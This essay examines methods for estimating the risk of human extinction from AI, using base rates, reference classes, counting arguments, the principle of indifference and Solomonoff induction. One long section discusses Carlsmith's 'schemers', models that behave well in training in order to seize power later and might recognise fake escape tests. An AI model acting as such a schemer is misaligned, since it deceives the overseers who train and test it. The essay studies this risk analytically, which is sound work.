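He has little faith in estimates based on the two classes of accidents. AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen recorded incidents, and probably fewer than ten. He fitted several statistical distributions to the death tolls and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths, but none passed a test of fit. The product figures range from the chance of dying from recalled meat to the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and it is unclear which of these defects corresponds to a misaligned AI.

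To combine the classes, he started from equal weights, reduced the weight of near-duplicates, and then adjusted the weights by judgement. He gave the most weight to the newly dominant species, followed by the known threats, and far less to the rest. The arithmetic mean of the results is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. The geometric mean is so much lower because tiny estimates affect it much more. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. So two forecasters could agree on every entry and weight and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred, only because they average differently.

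### Eighty-one inventions and no extinctions

Inventions are the clearest case, because estimating the next one's risk from the past record takes only a short calculation. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that people at the time might reasonably have feared would cause an extinction-level catastrophe. His figures correspond to 81 such inventions, none of which wiped out humanity.

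Let p be the unknown rate at which threatening inventions cause extinction. A forecaster needs a prior over the possible values of p, and a convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The positive numbers a and b set its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). If the rate is p and the inventions are independent, the probability of n inventions without an extinction is (1 − p)^n. Conditionalising on that record multiplies the density by this factor, which gives another Beta distribution with b + n in place of b. The probability that the next invention causes extinction is the mean of the new distribution:

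a / (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff set a and b to 0.5, the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they want to assume as little as possible. With n at 81, the estimated risk is 0.5/82, or 0.61%. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the optimist her 99% in the urn example, sets a and b to 1, so that every rate is equally probable beforehand. The estimate is then 1/83, or 1.2%, which is about twice as high, even though both priors are supposed to express ignorance and both start from a 50% chance of extinction per invention.

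The count is as debatable as the prior. Freitas-Groff also counted broad categories of invention, so that a device and its replacement would not count as two inventions. That leaves nine categories and raises his estimate to 5%. Another definition leaves the equivalent of about seven inventions and raises it to 6.3%. The table below adds a forecaster who starts at 1% instead of 50%, perhaps because humanity has already lasted hundreds of thousands of years.

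| Prior | Risk before the record | After 9 categories | After 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 5.0% | 0.61% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.012% |

The highest and lowest results in the table differ by a factor of about 750, although all of them use the same history. The prior has this much influence because no invention has caused extinction, so the numerator is just a, which the forecaster chooses. If k of the inventions had caused extinction, the numerator would be a + k, and a moderately large k would outweigh any difference in a. With ten extinctions in 81 inventions, for example, the Jeffreys prior gives 12.8% and the Laplace prior gives 13.3%.

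The likelihoods also show that the record is good evidence against high rates but barely distinguishes between low ones. If the rate were above about 5.5%, the chance of 81 harmless inventions would be less than 1%. At a rate of 1 in 100 the chance is 44%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 99%, so the likelihood ratio between these two rates is only slightly above 2. The history of invention therefore tells a forecaster very little about whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%, and most of the argument about AI is over differences of that size or not much larger. Freitas-Groff thinks his invention figures should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because they start from even odds and ignore everything else people know.

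If one of the 81 inventions had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to compile the record, so anyone who compiles it is certain to find no extinctions, whatever the true rate. A forecaster who takes her own existence for granted should therefore assign the record a probability of 1 at every value of p. The likelihood ratios then all equal 1, so her posterior equals her prior, and her estimate stays at 50% under both the Jeffreys and Laplace priors.

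That seems too drastic. Someone who has crossed a frozen lake eighty times would not be alive to reflect on it if she had fallen through, but she still has good reason to believe that the ice is thick. We can avoid the drastic result by treating the observer's existence as evidence instead of taking it for granted, as *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) does by including it in the likelihood. For the inventions, this restores the factor (1 − p)^n, because the observer could not exist if humanity had died out earlier. The same paper discusses the doomsday argument, according to which we can infer from a person's place in the order of human births that the total number of humans who will ever live is probably not vastly greater than the number born so far. That argument also needs a reference class, because it depends on which creatures count as human.

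Freitas-Groff raises the problem of survival for natural threats such as asteroids. He thinks it affects recent human-made threats less, because they have had little time to wipe out any observers. It also doesn't affect disasters that leave survivors, so a historian can count reactor accidents and near-launches of nuclear missiles without correcting for it. She will still need some theory to estimate the risk of extinction from those counts.

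### The reference class problem

The choice among 81 inventions, nine categories and seven inventions is an example of a general difficulty. Any event belongs to many classes, the frequency of an outcome differs between them, and the data don't determine which class is right. For example, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates, and a fifty-year-old woman may be both. Narrowing the class to people who share all her characteristics doesn't help, because she is the only member and nobody knows yet when she will die.

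The megafauna figures show how much the estimate can depend on the choice of reference class. Humans eliminated 50% of megafauna species. They are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have driven nothing extinct. If the class is "great apes" instead of "humans", the average share eliminated per species therefore falls to 6.25%. If the class is "primates", of which there are about 450 species, it falls to 0.11%. Someone who considers human intelligence the relevant precedent for AI will choose "humans", while someone who thinks cleverness in general is relevant may choose "primates".

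The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem remains even if probabilities are not frequencies. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, and that share depends on how one divides up the cases. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to specify which features belong to the set-up. On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which varies with the evidence one includes.

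Hájek argues that the reference class problem also affects subjectivists, who regard probabilities as degrees of belief. They can adopt any coherent number, but he objects that a theory this permissive cannot explain why anybody should be guided by it. Once subjectivists require beliefs to fit observed frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Another philosopher had proposed that doctors treat the probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief, and Devanesan replies that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations to base that belief on.

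Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. A species can have one probability of dying out given that humans arrive and another given that some primate arrives, without the two conflicting. He concedes that this does not settle which probability to act on in practice.

As with Norton's bismuth and wax, we need to know what facts make the class relevant. Humans wiped out other animals through hunting and disease, among other things, and an AI might do neither. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all instances of a species expanding and using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. But an optimist denies that AI systems will behave like that, partly because people design them, whereas the extinct animals had no say in how humans turned out. She will therefore reject the class for the same reason she rejects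 the conclusion. The argument from megafauna is not premise-circular, since the extinctions are evidence about what some capable agents have done, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think AI is relevantly similar to those agents.

The general case for using reference classes has a similar weakness. Freitas-Groff cites psychologists who found that people usually forecast better when they start from how often similar events have happened, and he recommends approaching new problems in a way that has worked on problems with known results. This advice is sensible, but it also relies on a reference class. It generalizes from past forecasting problems, such as business projects and elections, to a new case that may not belong with them.

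### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI extinction is so unlike those problems that it has no usable reference class. They distinguish three ways a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic of a probability, and add that each requires the two to share some basic assumptions that neither can prove. This is consistent with Hume's argument that induction rests on an assumption we cannot prove.

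An inductive estimate uses the frequency of past events, as car insurers do. A deductive estimate comes from a model of how something works. For example, in one story Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has deduced that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, without an explicit derivation.

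Narayanan and Kapoor would accept an estimate of the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones occur, even though nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation. Researchers can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. This combination of induction and deduction works because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which there is no comparable model.

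Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the precedents people have proposed for AI, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these shows whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". AI researchers in one large survey gave estimates ranging from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that forecasters' past scores could show whose estimate of such a rare event to trust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes AI risk more seriously but also says that there is no standard method for calculating its probability.

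Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities, and object only to governments using these particular probabilities of AI doom. Some critics go further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the view that a valid probability requires both earlier occurrences and known mechanisms, so any probability of AI doom is invalid. This is too strict, because it would also rule out estimating the risk of human extinction from an asteroid, which has a known mechanism but has never happened.

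### Does a poor estimate beat none?

Narayanan and Kapoor call human extinction from AI "an event like no other", but add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". Every event is unique in some respects. The forecaster Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but also a failed negotiation and a forced currency conversion, both of which had precedents. If similarity comes in degrees, distant precedents should count for less than close ones, but showing that they count for nothing requires a further argument.

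Some of the precedents are probably informative about AI risk. Many arguments for AI risk are general claims about intelligent agents, such as that almost any agent will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. As Freitas-Groff notes, claims this general have implications for animals, so the history of animals can count for or against them. If clever species had always left their neighbours alone, that would be some evidence against the pessimist. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this history is evidence about what an uncontrolled AI might do, and hardly any evidence about whether people will lose control of one.

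Freitas-Groff also responds to the objection that choosing classes turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that supports its view. He thinks some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results is informative even if no single result is. He takes the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 to show that worrying about AI does not require multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and that anyone who puts extinction above 50% has to rely on something very specific. Among his figures for extinction, only those for megafauna and recalled car models exceed 50%, and car recalls are weak evidence about human extinction.

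This is a fair use of the numbers, but the range covers only different ways of combining the classes he thought of. It is not a confidence interval, and the true risk could fall outside it. A pessimist could also argue that the megafauna extinctions are the only useful precedent, since humans are the most intelligent species so far, and Freitas-Groff admits that this could point to a greater threat from AI than from humans. His range also covers only extinction. When he asked what share of human resources AI might come to control, his classes gave estimates between 5% and 60%, and a permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

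Such a wide range is useful for some decisions but not others. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe. If it costs 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy, its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the risk is above 2%. Freitas-Groff's range includes risks above and below 2%, so it isn't enough to decide whether to adopt the measure. If the measure costs only 0.001% of what the catastrophe would destroy, the threshold drops to 0.002%. The whole range is above that, so the measure is worth adopting even at the lowest risk in the range.

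A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to accept or reject the measure, and by this calculation rejecting it makes sense only if the risk is below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

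They have a partial answer based on legitimacy. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so only those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. Many people will find this view of the burden of proof attractive, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. If the risk is real, a decision not to restrict AI also imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

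## Counting possible AI goals to argue that most are dangerous

Some pessimists count the goals a future AI system might acquire, rather than past events as Freitas-Groff did. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument: if a space of possibilities contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. People often read Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's claim that most possible goals are incompatible with human survival as an argument of this kind. The most carefully stated version concerns AI systems that behave well only as a strategy.

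### Many reasons to behave well

Developers train a model mainly by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, in whatever direction improves its score, or reward. This selects for behaviour that earns reward, whatever the motive. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how likely an advanced model is to be a "schemer", which performs well in training in order to gain power later.

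Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will do well. So will a model that wants reward itself, or one that wants round gold objects, if coins are the only such objects it meets in training. Each of these needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer might want as many paperclips as possible over the whole future, or as many staples, or as much happiness. If it understands that it is in training, and expects good behaviour to keep its goal intact until it can act freely, it will collect coins too. The counting argument then runs as follows:

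1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still earn high reward.
3. So more of the possible high-reward models are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The second premise is true only if scheming is a good strategy, and Carlsmith is unsure that it is. Good behaviour might not stop training from changing the model's goal. Even if the first three steps are correct, the fourth doesn't follow without an assumption about how SGD selects among the possible models.

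The strict version of the argument assumes that SGD is about equally likely to select any of the possible models. Carlsmith does not rely on this version, which he compares to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor way to predict his choice. SGD might similarly be more likely to select one kind of model than another.

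Counting can also make a target seem harder to hit than it is. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but factories still build cars. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of SGD can halve the remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel that advantage, and he thinks training a very large model might involve more than a million steps. But this only works if selection removes schemers faster than non-schemers. If both earn the same reward, selecting for reward leaves the odds at 2^100 to 1. Carlsmith hopes that schemers would earn somewhat less, because they have to spend effort working out how good behaviour serves their goals and looking for opportunities to escape.

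He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a further reason to think training would avoid them, scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and wonders whether he finds it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat more capable than humans, assuming that developers train it by standard methods and that it has coherent goals and understands its situation.

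### Why don't neural networks just memorise?

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would predict that SGD produces networks that memorise their training examples and never generalise. There are vastly more ways to memorise than to generalise, because a network that memorises can give any answers at all to questions it has not seen, while one that generalises has to get them roughly right.

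Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set fixes the answers for only 992 pairs. If every remaining assignment were equally likely, a trained network would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

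This has the same structure as the urn example in which every sequence of colours was equally probable, so drawing a hundred white balls left the chance of another at 50%. If all functions that fit the training data are equally probable, no amount of data supports any prediction about a new case. Anyone who thinks neural networks learn must reject that distribution, so the objection refutes a strict counting argument that counts functions.

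The networks generalise even though they can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on data outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. SGD avoids such bad solutions even though they exist close to the good ones. In one of the experiments, it found a network that scored 98.5% on new data, although nearby settings of the parameters fitted the training data just as well and scored below 53% on new data.

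Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. In an online reply, Carlsmith accepted that hazy counting would have given substantial weight to memorisation, but he thought this would have been reasonable before anyone knew the result. He extended the story about Bob so that the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob turns out to have gone golfing. Someone who had leaned towards the cinema was wrong, but her mistake gives her little reason to think that Bob avoids Chinese restaurants. Another reader pointed out that researchers had worked for years on preventing memorisation, so its absence today doesn't show that they were wrong to expect it.

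The golfing example probably understates the problem, because both counts concern SGD. If a forecaster finds that counting badly misleads her about SGD in one case, she has some reason to trust it less in another. How much less depends on why SGD avoids memorising. Carlsmith asked what property generalising networks have that schemers lack. If the property is simplicity, schemers may have it too, since they can have very simple goals. If the property is behaving the same way on new data as on old data, a schemer might also have it, because it pursues the same goal throughout.

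Belrose and Pope argued that scheming needs long chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement because deep networks work much like collections of shallower ones. They also argued that SGD favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that it can escape. These arguments are relevant, but they are empirical claims about SGD and need their own evidence. Showing that a counting argument fails removes one reason to think scheming is likely, but it doesn't by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

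### The principle of indifference

These counts rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we know of nothing that favours one of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave it that name (Drory 2015, *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*), although the idea is older.

The principle is hard to give up completely. Carlsmith asked his critics to imagine a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. With no other clues, the probability that a resident called Mortimer Snodgrass is the murderer should surely be near one in a thousand, and anyone who rejects the principle needs another way to explain why.

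Unfortunately, its answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about which goal a model will acquire. She considers two hypotheses, that the goal is dangerous and that it is harmless, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Her colleague lists a hundred specific goals, of which 99 are dangerous, and gets 99/100. A third forecaster notices that the one harmless goal, say honesty, has 99 versions, depending on what the model counts as honest. There are now 99 dangerous goals out of 198, so the probability is 1/2 again. All three have the same evidence. Carlsmith sorts high-reward models into four kinds, of which schemers are one, so indifference between the kinds would give 1/4. (This happens to equal his own estimate, but he does not derive it this way.)

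In the murder case, the obvious way to count suspects is by person, and nobody can make Mortimer more suspicious by describing him in greater detail. There is no obvious way to count goals, because wanting paperclips, wanting steel paperclips and wanting paperclips before the year 3000 could be three goals or three versions of one.

A forecaster can make the hazy argument more exact by spreading her confidence over several divisions of the possible goals. Suppose she gives half her confidence to the view that SGD is equally likely to produce either kind of goal, and half to the view that it is equally likely to produce any of the hundred goals. Her probability of a dangerous goal is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 74.5%. If there are 2^100 dangerous goals for each harmless one, this rises only to about 75%. If she gives the second view 10% of her confidence instead of half, it falls to about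 55%, and it falls further if she thinks SGD may strongly favour harmless goals. So once there are many dangerous goals, adding more hardly changes the result. It depends almost entirely on how much she trusts each view of SGD, and counting goals doesn't help her decide that.

### Bertrand's paradox

Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so we can't solve this problem by dividing the space as finely as possible and counting the parts. We instead need a measure, which assigns sizes to regions of the space. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 how much the choice of measure can matter.

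In Bertrand's puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than the triangle's sides. The chord is longer whenever its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. As Drory explains, Bertrand obtained at least three answers by applying indifference to different quantities.

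| Quantity chosen at random | Chords longer than the side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chord's direction from a corner of the triangle | Those passing between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| The midpoint's distance from the centre | Those with a distance below half a radius | 1/2 |
| The midpoint's position inside the circle | Those in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

None of these calculations contains a mistake. Each treats all values of some quantity as equally likely, but equal steps in one quantity don't correspond to equal steps in another. AI raises the same problem. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, so treating all settings as equally likely can make some behaviours more likely than others. A forecaster who wants to assign equal probabilities has to choose whether to assign them to parameter settings or to behaviours.

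### Entropy, symmetry and explanation

The physicist E. T. Jaynes developed two of the best-known repairs. The first is the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, from the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the greatest entropy, so as not to assume anything extra.

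If the forecaster knows only the list of possibilities, the principle gives them equal probabilities, so the answers are still 1/2 for two hypotheses and 99/100 for a hundred goals. The principle is more useful when she has more information. If she learns that the 99 dangerous goals have a total probability of 20%, she can use it to divide the 20% equally among them, but she cannot use it to derive the 20%. For continuous quantities, she also needs a reference measure to define entropy, and if she has no other information, the principle just returns that measure.

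Jaynes's second repair uses symmetry. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer should stay the same if somebody rotates, enlarges or moves the circle. In Drory's account of the argument, the symmetries under rotation and enlargement limit the answer to (1/2)^q, where q is unknown. To find q, Jaynes imagined throwing long straws at a circle drawn on the floor. If the circle moves slightly, the same straw makes a different chord, with a different midpoint. Requiring the distribution of chords to stay the same gives q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes threw real straws and got results consistent with this.

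Drory then replaces the straws with darts. Each dart marks the midpoint of a chord, which the thrower then draws. If the circle moves, the dart marks the same midpoint but a different chord. Requiring that moving the circle make no difference now gives q = 2, so the answer is 1/4. A third procedure uses a spinner to choose a point on the circumference and then a direction. It respects the same symmetries and gives 1/3. Jaynes's experiment therefore confirmed a prediction about thrown straws, but it didn't show that throwing straws is the right way to choose a chord. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that indifference requires only rotational symmetry here, and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with that symmetry.

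Others have tried averaging over every way of choosing a chord. In *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) claim that the problem has a unique solution once we specify what is being thrown. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected that such an average needs a measure over the ways of throwing, which brings back the original problem. In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) replies that many different measures over the ways of throwing give the same average, provided they treat regions of equal size alike. But he concedes that averaging cannot determine which regions are equal in size.

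His proof starts by supposing that the probabilities along a line stay the same however we rearrange it. Swapping pieces of equal length shows that equal lengths have equal probabilities, so the first quarter of the line has a probability of 1/4. But we could also squeeze the first half of the line, which has a probability of 1/2, into the first quarter and stretch the other half to fill the rest. The first quarter would then need a probability of 1/2, which is a contradiction. Sassoli de Bianchi concludes that the notion of size has to come from the physical process that produces the chord. If the same is true of AI goals, the notion of size for a set of goals has to come from training.

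The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope do not accept his view, and argue that it would not save the counting argument even if it were right, because an AI's goals are only a convenient summary of its behaviour and so cannot explain it. Carlsmith replied that people's goals do explain what they do, since someone may buy a flight to New York because she wants to go there. Whether the goals of advanced AI systems will explain their behaviour in the same way is a factual question about how those systems work, so a forecaster needs to know something about AI before applying Huemer's rule.

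Statisticians often worry less about whether indifference is justified. *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) describes the old debate over it as having little appeal today, because priors are now recognised as reference tools for handling data, not expressions of truth. That attitude makes sense when enough data will arrive to outweigh a poor prior. It is less helpful for scheming, because a schemer and a sincere model can behave identically throughout training. If they do, the likelihood ratio for that behaviour is 1, and the posterior equals the prior however long training lasts.

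### Counting what training tends to find

The remaining way to repair the counting argument is to weight each possible model by how likely SGD is to find it. Carlsmith discusses work by Mingard and colleagues in which SGD behaves approximately like a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the training data. If so, a function is more likely when more settings produce it. Networks can then generalise even though most functions that fit the data are useless, because the useful ones can take up far more of the parameter space. Several defenders of counting arguments told Belrose and Pope that they had always meant something like this, or a weighting by program length, and had never assumed all functions were equally likely.

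This argument no longer rests on ignorance, because developers choose how to set the parameters before training begins, and researchers can sample those settings and check which functions they produce. Similarly, we give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because, as Belrose and Pope pointed out, people make dice to behave that way. Someone who thought every orientation of a die equally likely would expect it to balance on a corner far more often than it does.

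Measured frequencies are a much better basis for a prior than a list of imaginable goals, but using them to predict scheming requires induction. Carlsmith cites an experiment on a simple network that turned a string of binary inputs into a single binary output, which found that simpler functions were more probable. Such a network has no long-term goals and no awareness of being trained, so the experiment could not measure how much of the parameter space schemers occupy. A forecaster who applies the result to advanced models assumes that the same bias towards simpler functions exists in them, and she also needs to know which models that bias favours.

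Good performance on new data doesn't establish which goal a system has learned either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran competently to the right-hand end and ignored it. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, just as "green" and "grue" fit all the emeralds examined so far, and SGD's inductive biases determined which one the agent learned. This shows that a system's skills can carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not, although the agent was not scheming.

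The researchers found this out by moving the coin. The equivalent test for a schemer would be to give it a real opportunity to seize power, which nobody should do, and a schemer might recognize a fake one. So the evidence about which models SGD tends to produce will have to come mostly from weaker models, from the internal workings of stronger ones, and from measurements of how much reward a model loses by doing the extra reasoning. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence of this kind could quickly override the count. Anyone who relies on that evidence would be using a local fact in Norton's sense, and would need some reason to think it still holds for models capable of scheming successfully.

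## Solomonoff's universal prior and the preference for simple hypotheses

Some defenders of counting arguments weight each possible model by program length instead of treating all models alike. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a universal prior that gives more weight to data that shorter computer programs can produce. His method, Solomonoff induction, applies Bayes's theorem to this prior. If it works, nobody has to choose a value of k for an urn or a measure over possible goals, because the same prior applies to every prediction problem. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, claim that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference.

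### A sum over programs

The method treats all observations as a string of 0s and 1s. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Any particular program p turns up with probability 2 to the minus its length in bits, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

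where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. (To avoid counting a program again with useless bits on the end, the sum includes only programs that need their last bit to produce x.) The predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is then M(x0)/M(x), where x0 is the string x followed by a 0.

Nobody can calculate M exactly for a universal computer, but a toy machine shows how the sum works. It has three commands. If the program starts with 0, the machine copies the rest of the program to the output. If it starts with 10, the machine repeats the next bit forever, and if it starts with 11, the machine repeats the next two bits forever. Suppose the observations so far are 010101. Two programs produce them:

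| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 (repeat "01") | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 |
| 0010101 (copy "010101") | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0 or 1, depending on the next coin flip |

The weights add up to 9/128. The repeating program puts all its weight on a next bit of 0 and the copying program puts half, for a total of 17/256. Dividing this by 9/128 gives a probability of 17/18, or about 94%, that the next bit is 0. After ten alternating bits the probability is 257/258, or 99.6%, because the copying program needs another bit for every observation and the repeating program doesn't.

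With a universal computer, the sum also includes programs that alternate for six bits and then print only 1s. Like the definition of "grue", such a program has to specify a switch, which usually makes it longer and so reduces its weight, though never to zero. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as combining Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler theories, with the ancient philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations.

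### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Suppose a computable process generates the data, meaning that some program can calculate the true probability of each next bit from the bits before it. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of that process. At every step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of each possible next bit, and square it. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of all these squared errors, over an infinite future, is at most

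K × ln 2 + a constant

where ln 2 is about 0.69. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes, this proof came 14 years after he had proposed the method.

The theorem is easiest to understand when the process has no randomness. The shortest program for the true sequence has a weight of 2^(−K), so M can never give the observed data a probability below that. This probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each bit in turn. If K is 20, the product must stay above about one in a million, so M can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence is.

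This is a strong result for such a weak assumption, but it doesn't show when the errors will happen. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that total bounds of this kind "say nothing about the nth prediction itself". If the shortest description is 100 bits long, the squared errors can total at most about 69 plus the constant. A confident prediction that turns out completely wrong adds only about 2, so the theorem permits one at any time.

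This is a serious limitation for AI risk. Suppose every AI system up to some level of capability is harmless and the first one above it kills everyone. A short program could describe that history. The method might predict safety with great confidence until the fatal system arrives, and its total error would still be within the bound. It would adjust its predictions only after everyone had died.

Another bound, on future errors, depends on the length of the shortest description of the true process given the past data. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. At the outset the bound allows errors on the order of a million. After the picture has appeared once, the bound allows very few, because "repeat that picture" is a short description. If the future will be very different from the past, the past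 data barely shorten the description and the bound stays high. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the bound therefore accounts for the uniformity of nature instead of assuming it. But to know how low the bound is, a forecaster would have to know how closely the future will resemble the past, which Hume said she could not establish.

### Does it justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff induction prefers simple hypotheses and provably converges, but that preference may not be why it converges. Rathmanner and Hutter offer another argument for preferring simple hypotheses, which starts from the principle of indifference. Suppose a program of at most 20 bits runs the world, and give every 20-bit string the same probability. We can extend a 4-bit program to 20 bits in 2^16, or 65,536, ways without changing what it does, but a 10-bit program in only 1,024 ways. The shorter program therefore gets 64 times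 the probability, without any assumption that the world is simple. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

The result depends on whether we are indifferent between programs or between output strings. If we give equal probability to all output strings, we get the prior from the urn example, under which observations never change our predictions. Giving equal probability to programs therefore needs its own defence.

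The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the method's success. He explains in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that we can obtain the same family of priors without fair coin flips. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 35%, while a program of five 0s has a probability of one in 100,000. Longer programs can now be far more probable than shorter ones, but the resulting priors still converge on the truth in every computable world, just as Solomonoff's do.

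They converge because they give every computable hypothesis some positive weight. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, then −ln w replaces K × ln 2 in the bound. This is finite for any positive w, whether or not simple hypotheses have larger weights. Someone could give the most weight to a bizarre, complicated hypothesis and still converge, although she would take longer if the true hypothesis started with very little weight.

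The online post *Justifying Induction* points out that a weak form of Occam's razor follows from the axioms of probability. There are infinitely many hypotheses, but their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Only finitely many can therefore have a probability above one in a billion, so all hypotheses beyond some level of complexity must fall below that. But this argument doesn't determine where that level is, or which of two particular hypotheses to prefer. The post accepts that nobody can prove the stronger razor that people use in practice.

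Sterkenburg's analysis also shows why the convergence theorem cannot justify Solomonoff's method without circularity. The theorem is a special case of a general result about Bayesian predictors. If we choose any list of hypotheses and give each a positive weight, the resulting predictor converges whenever one of them is true. For example, a predictor that considers only "always 1" and "always 0" will succeed if one of these is true. In each case, we build an assumption into the predictor and then prove that the predictor succeeds if the assumption is true. For Solomonoff's method, the assumption is that a computable process generates the data. The proof is sound, but it gives someone who doubts this assumption no reason to accept it.

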